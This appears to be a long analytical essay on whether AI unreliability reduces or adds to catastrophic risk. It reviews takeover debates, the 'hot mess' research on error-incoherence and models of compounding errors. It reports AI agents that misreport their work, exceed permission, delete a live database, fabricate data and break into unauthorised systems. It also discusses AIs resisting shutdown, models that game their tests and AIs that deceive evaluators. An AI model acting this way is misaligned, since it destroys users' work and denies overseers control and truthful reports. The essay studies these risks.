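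The objection is harder to answer once the organisations also have AI. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people who work with its help. They predicted, for instance, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. *ai is not normal technology* describes that prediction, and a similar one about persuasion, as already wrong or soon to be. However, an AI that only matched such teams would not refute the forecasting prediction.

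Grace similarly argues that an AI agent would produce pictures much faster than a person could in 2015, but hardly faster than a person using the image generators of late 2022. An agent might still have an advantage in fast-moving situations, where a person loses time by stopping to consult a tool, but that delay matters little for a large, important decision.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applied this reasoning to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems with the wrong goals may wipe out humanity. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he pointed out that the scenario assumes extremely fast construction. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters to protect against engineered diseases by then.

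Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, agreed in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of the essay, that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular plan of attack. But he doubted that such a rival would exist in time. He expected power to be concentrated in very few hands by then, and feared that a friendly AI six months behind the leader would lose. Others in the discussion disagreed about the delay. Tom Davidson thought six months would matter little, because building physical infrastructure takes years.

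Abram Demski raised a different problem. The defenders' technology would itself come from AI, and if the best systems were all on the same side, they could fail to produce the crucial defences or produce poor ones. Davidson suggested that a company could check for this by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and having human experts draw up their own list. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be grounds for suspicion. Kokotajlo replied that staff would probably never agree on whether an omission meant sabotage or an ordinary difference of opinion.

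The objection raises the standard an AI has to meet. How much this protects us depends on whether the defenders' systems are nearly as good as the attacker's and fail independently of it. A thousand guardian AIs protect us much less if they all come from the same training process and share its flaws. But the objection doesn't show that unreliability protects us, since Buterin's defences are meant to work even if the attacker never crashes.

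### A good average with a fatal weakness

An AI could also outperform people on average and still fail because it is bad at one essential task. Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the others. An AI that succeeds 99 per cent of the time at nine steps but only 20 per cent of the time at the tenth has an average of 91 per cent, but it completes the plan only 18 per cent of the time. A human organisation that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at every step has a slightly lower average but completes the plan 35 per cent of the time.

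Evolution has produced animals with a similar problem. Klotz mentions *Smilodon*, the sabre-toothed cat, whose teeth were excellent for killing large prey but became a fatal liability when that prey grew scarce. Amateur players have found comparable blind spots in Go programs that beat professionals.

In an online debate, one critic of AI risk expected AI to be especially flawed at tasks it wasn't built for, such as conquering the planet. The critic argued that developers will fix the faults that harm an AI's main work and leave others alone, and compared these remaining faults to Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracy theories, which never harmed his chess. A reader replied that companies will want AI systems that can plan strategically, break into and defend computers, and run large organisations, so they will train many of the skills a takeover needs. An AI could also avoid a step it does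 badly or pay a person to do it, but only if it knew about the weakness, and people are often unaware of their own blind spots.

### Capability without a drive for control

An AI that could take control from humans might never try to. Grace uses "superhuman" for systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and argues that being superhuman doesn't imply wanting power. A system that works to make Walmart profitable might forecast demand and plan years ahead without considering a plot to manipulate everyone's brains, because training gave it no tendency to behave that way. Grace adds that ruling the universe would help with almost any goal, including finding romance, but that people rarely try it because it would take an absurd amount of effort. An AI might need much less effort, but nobody knows how much less.

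Russell thinks the danger comes from pursuing almost any fixed objective. A machine cannot achieve its objective once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off even without an instinct for self-preservation. Grace questions whether training will usually produce machines that pursue objectives so determinedly, since a system can lean towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about.

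People might also give up control without any AI seeking it. AI Impacts describes a path on which AI systems become much better than humans at making decisions, people hand over more and more decisions to them, and humanity eventually loses control of the future. Relative reliability matters directly on this path, because a manager has good reason to use whichever adviser makes fewer mistakes. AI Impacts also gives the counterargument that people already use software far superior to themselves without becoming powerless, and can make AI systems compete for their trust.

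Carlsmith treats these questions separately in his estimate. He starts with AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and military strategy. He then asks whether people will have strong incentives to deploy it, whether safe versions will be much harder to build, whether some systems will seek power, and whether they will succeed in permanently disempowering humanity. In 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later raised it to more than 10 per cent.

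## The case that unreliable AI is itself the danger

Lanier expected an AI's mistakes to stop it, while his critics expected it to win in spite of them. Both sides treat mistakes as obstacles for the AI. But many mistakes leave a machine running and doing the wrong thing, and people who hold the third position think much of the danger from AI comes from mistakes of this kind.

### Errors that disable and errors that misdirect

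*Superintelligence 12* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares two ways a satellite navigation device can go wrong. If someone connects the wires inside it wrongly, it will probably not work at all, but if the driver types in the wrong address, it will guide the car efficiently to the wrong place.

The post suggests that the effect of an error depends on the level at which it occurs. Engineers build devices so that people can use them without knowing how the parts work. A faulty part tends to break the machine, while a mistake in the instructions leaves it working at the wrong job. An AI's goals are more like the instructions than the parts. Bostrom called a failure "malignant" if it involves human extinction, and such a failure requires a great deal of success first, because a machine that barely runs could not cause it. In one of his examples, people ask an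 AI to make them smile, and it manipulates their facial muscles because its goal is the smile itself, even though it may know what they meant.

The Windows crash that Lanier joked about would be a disabling error. Developers find such errors quickly because nothing works until they fix them. A misdirecting error can go unnoticed for much longer because the system appears to work.

The rule about levels has exceptions. A navigation device with an out-of-date map has a fault somewhere in the middle, and it will send a driver to a bridge that closed last year. Trained models tolerate small changes to their numbers and also lack clear layers. Even a broken chip can produce a believable wrong answer, as American missile warning staff discovered in 1980.

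### The incompetence gap

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (2025), a post on LessWrong, argues that even an AI far more intelligent than people will keep getting things wrong. Anything that learns has to attempt things it cannot yet do, and some attempts will fail. Greater intelligence does not prevent this, because there is always a harder task to attempt. The post uses the term "incompetence gap" for the difference between what an AI attempts and what it can do reliably.

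On this view, even as AI improves, people keep trusting it with tasks it can't do reliably, and its mistakes become more serious as the tasks get bigger. If a new model fails half as often as the old one, but its owners trust it with jobs in which each failure does ten times as much damage, the expected damage per job is five times as high.

The post concedes that incompetence slightly lowers the risk of a deliberate takeover, since an AI might bungle the attempt. But wiping out humanity would not stay for long in the AI's "stretch zone", the range of tasks it can attempt but not yet do dependably. The author mainly fears that an AI will kill people by accident, through errors they cannot recognise. The author also does not expect a quiet period in which AI only gains ability, because companies will put it to use at every stage.

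One reader replied that mistakes would almost disappear above some extreme level of intelligence. A superintelligence could build a simulation from its observations and test its plans there with little effort. Simulation works very well for board games, and Go programs have learned by playing millions of games against themselves at no risk to anyone. It is harder where nobody knows all the rules, because the simulation may leave out whatever would make a plan fail. The same reader thought the first human-level AI might be a good engineer but a bad strategist, and so might build a more powerful successor whose goals suited neither people nor itself.

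A stronger objection is that the gap is partly a choice. Hospitals do not let trainee surgeons operate alone on the hardest cases, and the owners of an AI could likewise confine it to work it has already shown it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most organisations to be this cautious. But this requires people to know the limits of the AI's competence, and they may not when the work is too difficult for them to check.

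AI safety research may be work of that kind. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Kendiukhov, 2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) summarises an argument by the researcher John Wentworth that disaster is more likely to come through "slop" than through a scheming AI. In his scenario, developers ask an early AI how to make a much stronger one safe. It gives an answer that looks right but that they cannot verify, and they build the stronger system anyway. The early AI is not trying to harm anyone, but it would have been far less dangerous if it had crashed.

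### The hot mess theory

If AI systems keep making mistakes, it matters whether those mistakes consistently serve one goal. In the usual takeover story, an AI very consistently pursues one wrong goal, for example by overthrowing governments to make more paperclips. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher then at Google, pointed out that this story assumes "supercoherence", meaning behaviour much more consistent than that of any human or human institution. He doubted this assumption because humans, who seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, change their goals and sabotage themselves. He also considered acting only in pursuit of a single goal a very strong constraint, and expected it to become harder to satisfy as a system became more complex.

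This led him to the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He tested it by asking 14 scientists, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning, to help with a survey. Some listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, which meant how well a single, fixed set of goals could explain an entry's behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them what he expected to find.

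Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the more intelligent one group ranked an entry, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that an AI with no consistent goal was the more likely outcome, and that its risks were closer to industrial accidents or misinformation than to a takeover. He also thought such an AI was less likely to surprise people, because its incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a consistent AI with the wrong goal might cooperate until its goal and human interests diverged.

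The survey is weak evidence, and he described it as a pilot. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may not have been judging the same thing. He also suggested that clever behaviour might look incoherent only because it is harder to understand. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, readers added that very simple things score too high on coherence. A thermostat looks perfectly coherent because it responds to one thing in one way, but few people would say it pursues a goal better than a person does.

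### Measuring how models go wrong

Sohl-Dickstein later moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and helped test the idea directly on AI systems. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's error into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes.

Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all its error comes from inconsistency. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100 and four models each answer it four times.

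| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 103, 103, 103, 103 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 97, 103, 97, 103 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 101, 105, 101, 105 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| D | 99, 101, 99, 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and B are equally inaccurate, but A is consistently wrong while B is right on average. D is by far the most accurate of the four but still has the highest possible error-incoherence, because error-incoherence depends on the kind of errors a model makes, not how many.

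Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead took models that were already trained and asked each one the same question repeatedly, at least 30 times in most experiments. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers can differ. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers also changed the worked examples in the prompt and had the leading models assign a probability to each option. They then calculated how far the model's average answer was from the correct one (the bias term) and how far its individual answers were from that average (the variance). They mainly used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Two other measures gave similar results.

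The team did this work in the summer of 2025, so the models are now well over a year old. They included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models from the Qwen3 family. The tasks came from tests including GPQA, which has difficult science questions, MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix real software faults. For SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which automated tests each repair passed. They also asked the models about AI risk, including how they would respond to being disconnected. Sonnet 4 answered one of these questions differently on nearly every attempt.

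The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, or by how many actions an agent took, and found this pattern on every task. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might have explained the pattern. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question and found that those longer than the median were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate. When the researchers instead raised the amount of reasoning a model was allowed, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

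Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues note that the trend on the hardest questions is noisy. Their later summary of the work describes the overall relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

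They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, which moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was shaped like a bowl in many dimensions, far steeper in some directions than in others. Each model learned to predict the optimiser's next step, then had to descend by following its own predictions. Larger models got closer to the bottom, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The models seemed to learn the right goal before they learned to pursue it consistently.

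Averaging several attempts, which researchers call ensembling, reduced the inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the group size, and the bias stayed the same. If model C in the table averaged four independent answers, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 0.31 to 0.1, but it would still be wrong by 3. Majority voting between copies relies on a similar effect. Neither method helps much when the first attempt has already changed something in the world, for example by deleting a database.

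Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained into the system. In their summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

They make an important exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. Bias, they explain, arises when a model departs from its training objective or when that objective departs from what its developers wanted. They expect greater capability to reduce variance and the first kind of bias. But greater capability will not correct a bad objective, so most of the remaining error in a very capable model with a badly chosen objective could be consistent. They therefore want more research on such objectives and on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training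 without doing what the score was meant to measure.

### Objections to the accident conclusion

The LessWrong user RobertM wrote the best-known criticism, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). RobertM accepted that errors became less consistent as tasks got longer, but thought the results on model size did not support the paper's claims about future AI. By RobertM's reading, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of those experiments.

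RobertM also objected to the word "incoherence", which suggests muddled behaviour in general. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an incoherence score of almost 1 but hardly ever goes wrong, and RobertM asked why anyone should be reassured by its score that it will not pursue a harmful goal. A rock would be extremely coherent, because it does the same thing every time. One of the researchers replied that the score is meaningless for a rock, because nobody has set it an objective. But the team agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion, and later revised its summary to clarify that it had measured only the make-up of the errors, not how often models fail or how consistently they act when they succeed.

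Bias is also an imperfect stand-in for a wrong goal. A small model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a large bias because it lacks knowledge, not because it wants anything. Bias from ignorance should shrink as models improve, and its disappearance is weak evidence about whether they have acquired bad goals. RobertM added that the paper "basically assumes away" AI systems that deliberately deceive their developers. A researcher on the team answered that such a system would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true when the deception shows up in the results, but an AI that behaved perfectly during the tests in order to act differently later would add nothing to the measured bias or variance.

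Hägele and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next, and only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems steadily pursue a fixed goal. RobertM replied that the same is true of producing grammatical English, which language models do very well. Developers do not pick systems at random, but train them to complete long, difficult tasks, which requires steady pursuit of a goal. The researcher on the team accepted that all interesting properties are rare in this sense, and said the open question was what the remaining failures would look like after training had eliminated most of them.

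Another critic argued that the main experiment does not show why longer reasoning goes with inconsistent errors. On some questions, only one or two of the options may have a short, plausible argument, while a longer argument can support any of them. Longer attempts would then spread over more options even if the length did not confuse the model. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out, because the effect would come from the question itself. This is a good objection to the claim that long reasoning causes inconsistent errors. It does not affect the observation that models' errors are less consistent on long tasks, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to rely on them.

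Other critics say that incoherence would not protect people even if the theory were right. One reader of the 2023 essay pointed out that humans often sabotage themselves and still decide the fate of gorillas. Another reader, in the LessWrong discussion, made the same point by noting that an amoeba may be far more coherent than a person, since nearly everything it does serves its survival, but a person can still kill it by pouring bleach down the drain. The US Congress makes binding laws even though the survey's raters put it near the bottom for coherence.

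Sohl-Dickstein saw part of this problem himself. He wrote that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises tenfold while the coherent fraction falls by half, the agent is still five times as effective. One participant in the discussion proposed calling this product "general competence" and substituting it for "intelligence" in all the familiar arguments about AI risk, which would then still hold. That participant also thought the market would select for general competence, because companies have little use for a brilliant AI that cannot stick to a task.

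The gorilla and amoeba examples show that a powerful agent can do great damage without being consistent. They are less convincing as evidence that such an agent could take over deliberately. Killing amoebas by pouring bleach down a drain takes no planning, and gorillas have lost their forests mostly to people who were not thinking about gorillas. Taking control of the world while people resist might require an AI to pursue one aim for months, across many copies. An AI that kept changing its aims would find that difficult, though it could still cause an accident in the process.

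### Misbehaviour that points the same way

More recent evidence suggests that some failures of AI agents are not random. In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model did better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had or had not done, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

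These errors leaned towards getting the job done, whereas a model that failed at random would stop too early about as often as it went too far. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and avoiding "laziness" when a model meets an obstacle. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), which carried the Wall Street Journal's article, reports that the model had improved on laziness. It seems plausible that training the model to persist also made it more willing to overstep, though OpenAI has not shown that this was the cause.

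Error-incoherence is a poor guide to behaviour of this kind. Suppose a model gives a false account of its work in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, and score each false account as 1 and each honest one as 0. The average squared error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is 1 − p. A model that lies about its work one time in five therefore scores 0.8, which looks like a hot mess even if every lie serves the same purpose, and a model that lies less often scores higher still. Researchers using this measure would identify a consistent deceiver only if they happened to test it in a situation where it nearly always lied.

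In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave hundreds of its internal agents a cybersecurity test, and they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mint reports that the Australian government and the United Nations later discovered that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive techniques to get into their websites. Nobody has suggested that the agents wanted to rule the world, but they stayed on task and were competent enough to get into systems they weren't authorized to access.

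Incidents like these fit neither the accident story nor the takeover story well. They are closest to the exception that Hägele and colleagues made for goals that developers train in by mistake. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, argues that some kinds of incompetence come from such goals and are therefore a reason to worry more about AI, not less. The behaviour that developers reward during training may not be quite what they want. For example, a coding model that is rewarded whenever the automated tests pass may learn to rewrite the tests. Its user would then see a bad programmer, even though the model may be quite good at what it was rewarded for.

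OpenAI's decision also supports the idea that unreliability slows adoption. The company found the faults and held the model back, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. However, holding back a release doesn't prevent incidents inside the company, and many of the publicly known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never intended to release. A company that tests its products carefully before launch may still run them on its own computers for months beforehand.

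### A deleted database and a false missile attack

A fairly ordinary mistake can do serious damage when an AI agent has too much access. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using Replit's coding agent to build an application. Although he had told it to make no changes to the code, the agent deleted his live database and then fabricated data to cover up the error, according to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025).

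When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent said a rollback would not work. He tried it himself and got the data back, which contradicts the OECD entry's description of the loss as permanent. Fortune (2025) reported that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or did not know its recovery options. The false answer could easily have done more harm than the deletion, because a more trusting customer would have given up.

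The agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and rated the episode 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes, according to Tom's Hardware (2025). Such statements are poor evidence of what went wrong. A language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation, and panic is plausible because people often mention it when explaining their own mistakes. We also can't tell from one incident whether the error was bias or variance without giving the agent the same job many times and counting how often it deleted the database.

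Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said Replit would automatically separate the database that developers experiment with from the one that customers use. It would also improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change the code. None of these changes required a more reliable agent. Software teams have long kept test and live databases apart because human programmers also delete data by mistake, and the same precaution limits the damage whether an agent makes a mistake or pursues an aim of its own.

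A much older case had far higher stakes and involved no AI. In 1980 the computers of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, produced three false warnings in ten days. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a US Department of Defense memo to President Jimmy Carter, traced all three to a single component, a multiplexer, which combines several data streams into one. The first warning, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and staff immediately recognised it as an anomaly. The second, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour.

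That night the main US warning centres all received notice of a large nuclear attack. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a telephone call at 3 am telling him to prepare to call the president. He later said that he had not woken his wife, because he assumed that everyone would be dead within 30 minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*

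UPI (2019) reported that officials blamed a failed computer chip and "faulty message design". NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages in the same form as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The broken chip replaced some of the zeros with other digits. If the test messages had looked different from real warnings, the same fault would have produced a harmless error. The chip failed at the lowest level of the system, where the navigation example would lead us to expect a breakdown, but the message design turned the failure into a misdirecting error.

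After the June 3 alarm, engineers changed the program so that it would recognise the error if it happened again, but the new code did not immediately identify a similar error three days later. Officers avoided disaster because they could compare the computers' warning with satellite and radar data, which showed no attack.

NORAD's computers already had a poor record. In November 1979 they had reported a missile launch drill as a real attack, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter of the "tremendous danger". Congress's auditors, the GAO, had been criticising the computer upgrade programme for years. Their report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists delays, rising costs and inadequate performance, and mentions three earlier reports since 1978. But the United States could not switch off its missile warning system until it worked better. This is a problem for the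 view that people will keep unreliable machines away from important work, because sometimes they already depend on a machine by the time they learn how bad it is, and have no replacement.

### Flawed software as an opening for attackers

Unreliable software is also dangerous because attackers can exploit it. A bug that rarely affects ordinary users may let an attacker read private data or take over a computer. The maintainers of PHP, a programming language that a large share of the world's websites use, have had to issue urgent fixes for critical flaws, for example in 2012 and 2024. Security researchers now use AI models to look for such flaws, and attackers can do the same.

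Banks, hospitals and governments run on the same bad software that Lanier thought would protect humanity, since a hostile machine would have to run on it too. A capable AI would not need to write perfect code to find the faults in theirs. An attacker can try a thousand websites and succeed by getting into one, whereas the owner of each website has to keep every attacker out. Defenders may find a flaw first, but a fix protects a website only after its owner has installed it.

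Kendiukhov extends this reasoning from software to people. He describes AI systems that are only moderately superhuman and cannot do anything extraordinary, but still defeat humanity because humanity is incompetent. Such an AI might make plenty of mistakes itself. It would depend on people leaving known faults unrepaired, ignoring warnings, or giving an agent access it does not need, as some already do.

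## How errors add up over long tasks and how redundancy contains them

Taking over the world would require many steps, as do smaller projects such as building a factory. If an AI occasionally makes a small mistake, its chance of completing every step may be tiny. This is the most precise form of the argument that unreliability protects people, because it can be written as a formula.

### The arithmetic of compounding

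Suppose a task has n steps, an AI gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, so that a mistake at one makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, the probability of success is p multiplied by itself n times:

P(success) = pⁿ

An AI that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. It completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

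The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used this formula to argue against language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes his slides, in which e is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones, and an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun wanted researchers to replace language models with a different design, and was not arguing that all AI will stay unreliable. In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption".

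The formula can also support optimism about long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate how many steps an AI can complete with a given probability of success s. The answer is ln s / ln p, where p is the probability of getting each step right. For a 50 per cent chance of success, an AI that gets 99 per cent of steps right can complete about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right can complete about 693. An improvement that would look negligible on a test of single steps therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

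The formula's accuracy for real systems depends on three assumptions, which Miranda (2026) sets out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the system never recovers from one. Miranda calculates that if 1 per cent of tokens were fatally wrong, a model would have a 50 per cent chance of making a fatal error within about 70 tokens, or a short paragraph. Models now write good answers many times that length, so either fatal errors are much rarer than 1 per cent or at least one of the assumptions is false.

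*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tokens barely matter. A model can pick a slightly odd synonym without harming the rest of its answer, whereas a wrong "not" may spoil everything after it. In the studies the paper cites, only 5 to 10 per cent of tokens really depend on distant parts of the text. If an answer of 1,000 tokens has 50 such key tokens, each wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the rest are practically safe, the answer is right about 60 per cent of the time. The paper does not fit its model of errors to data, and it acknowledges that nobody has yet measured the model's quantities together on one test.

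Errors can also build up faster than pⁿ predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of common words, each paired with a number, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total of their numbers. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Even so, the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its attempts.

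The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors this record contained, the more new errors the models made, and larger models were no better. This is probably because models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem. When asked for many steps in a single turn, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar "accuracy cliff" in repetitive tasks. The cliff typically came after 10 to 300 items, and beyond it accuracy fell faster than it would if errors were independent.

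### A half-life for AI agents

Real work seldom comes in equal steps, so it is hard to say what n is. The philosopher Toby Ord got round this by measuring tasks in time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used results from METR, a research organisation that had tested AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each would take a skilled person. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in every minute of the task, counted in the minutes a person would need. If h is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is

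P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work is less likely to complete two days' work. If it has a 50 per cent chance of getting Monday's work right, it has only a 25 per cent chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right.

The same equation gives the longest task an agent can do at any required success rate q:

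Horizon at q = h × ln q / ln 0.5

The horizon at an 80 per cent success rate is about 32 per cent as long as the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate. The fraction falls to 1.4 per cent at a 99 per cent success rate and 0.14 per cent at 99.9 per cent. Each additional nine in the success rate shortens the horizon by a factor of about ten.

The model fitted METR's data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of about 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He thought the model fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one, though he had not run a formal comparison. The human testers did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies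 a success rate of about 0.4 per cent at 12 hours, or eight half-lives, but their actual rate was still above 20 per cent. People may be better than AI agents at correcting their mistakes, though Ord noted that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard in February 2026 after seeing a new analysis of METR's data. It used a Weibull curve, which adds a number k to the formula:

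P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1. When k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The choice of k makes a large difference for an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
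|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

A falling hazard therefore makes an agent less dependable on short tasks but more likely to succeed at very long ones. On a 40-hour task, the same agent would succeed 20 per cent of the time instead of 6 per cent.

The lower rows of the table are guesswork, because several curves agree near the 50 per cent horizon and diverge far from it. Ord pointed out that the Weibull curve puts the 99 per cent horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's curve gives, and that METR's curve fits slightly better. In a March 2026 research note, METR tried about a dozen ways of fitting the results of Claude Opus 4.6, and reasonable choices changed even the model's 80 per cent horizon by a factor of two.

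It is also doubtful that the hazard falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this cannot be determined from METR's curves, because they compare short tasks with long ones and do not track the hazard within a single task. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The hazard is constant within every task. But the overall success rate drops by 28 per cent over the first hour of task length, and by only about 7 per cent of its remaining value between ten and eleven hours, because by then nearly all the agent's successes come from the easy tasks.

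Giving an agent the same task twice provides better evidence. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty. If the hazard falls, the agent is more likely to succeed at the two-hour task, because it is less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first. Zhao made this comparison with two sets of METR's results and found no sign of a falling hazard in any model. For the five strongest models in the earlier set, the data suggested a rising hazard. In the later set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

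This conclusion rests on assumptions that the data can't confirm, for instance that repeated runs are independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. A rising hazard might mean that mistakes lead to more mistakes, or only that tasks become harder for an AI faster than they become longer for a person. Zhao says researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths to find out which.

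For now, assuming a constant hazard gives a decent first estimate for tasks near an agent's 50 per cent horizon, but is unreliable for tasks that are much shorter or longer. None of the tasks in METR's March 2026 set would take a person more than 30 hours, so all of these curves are weak evidence about plans that last for months.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The most damaging assumption in the compounding argument is that a system never recovers from an error. Miranda suggests replacing it with a model that has two states, on track and off track. At each step, a system that is on track goes off track with probability e, and one that is off track recovers with probability r. Over many steps, the probability that the system is on track approaches r / (r + e). If e is 1 per cent and r is 20 per cent, that is about 95 per cent, whether the task has a thousand steps or a million. Miranda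 proposes testing this model against pⁿ on real systems but has not yet reported results.

Language models recover from some of their errors. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a LessWrong discussion from 2023, one commenter pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, then notice and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise as the text gets longer. Another commenter observed that LeCun's argument would apply equally to evolution and science, which are also very long sequences of fallible steps. Evolution discards errors through natural selection, and science does so through experiment.

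Engineers often save a system's state at intervals, creating checkpoints from which it can recover after an error. Take the 100-step task again, which is likely to fail on a single attempt with 99 per cent accuracy at each step. If an AI checks its work only at the end and starts over whenever it has failed, it will need about 273 steps on average to finish. If it checks after every ten steps and repeats only those ten when it finds a mistake, it will need about 111, which is 11 per cent more than a run without errors.

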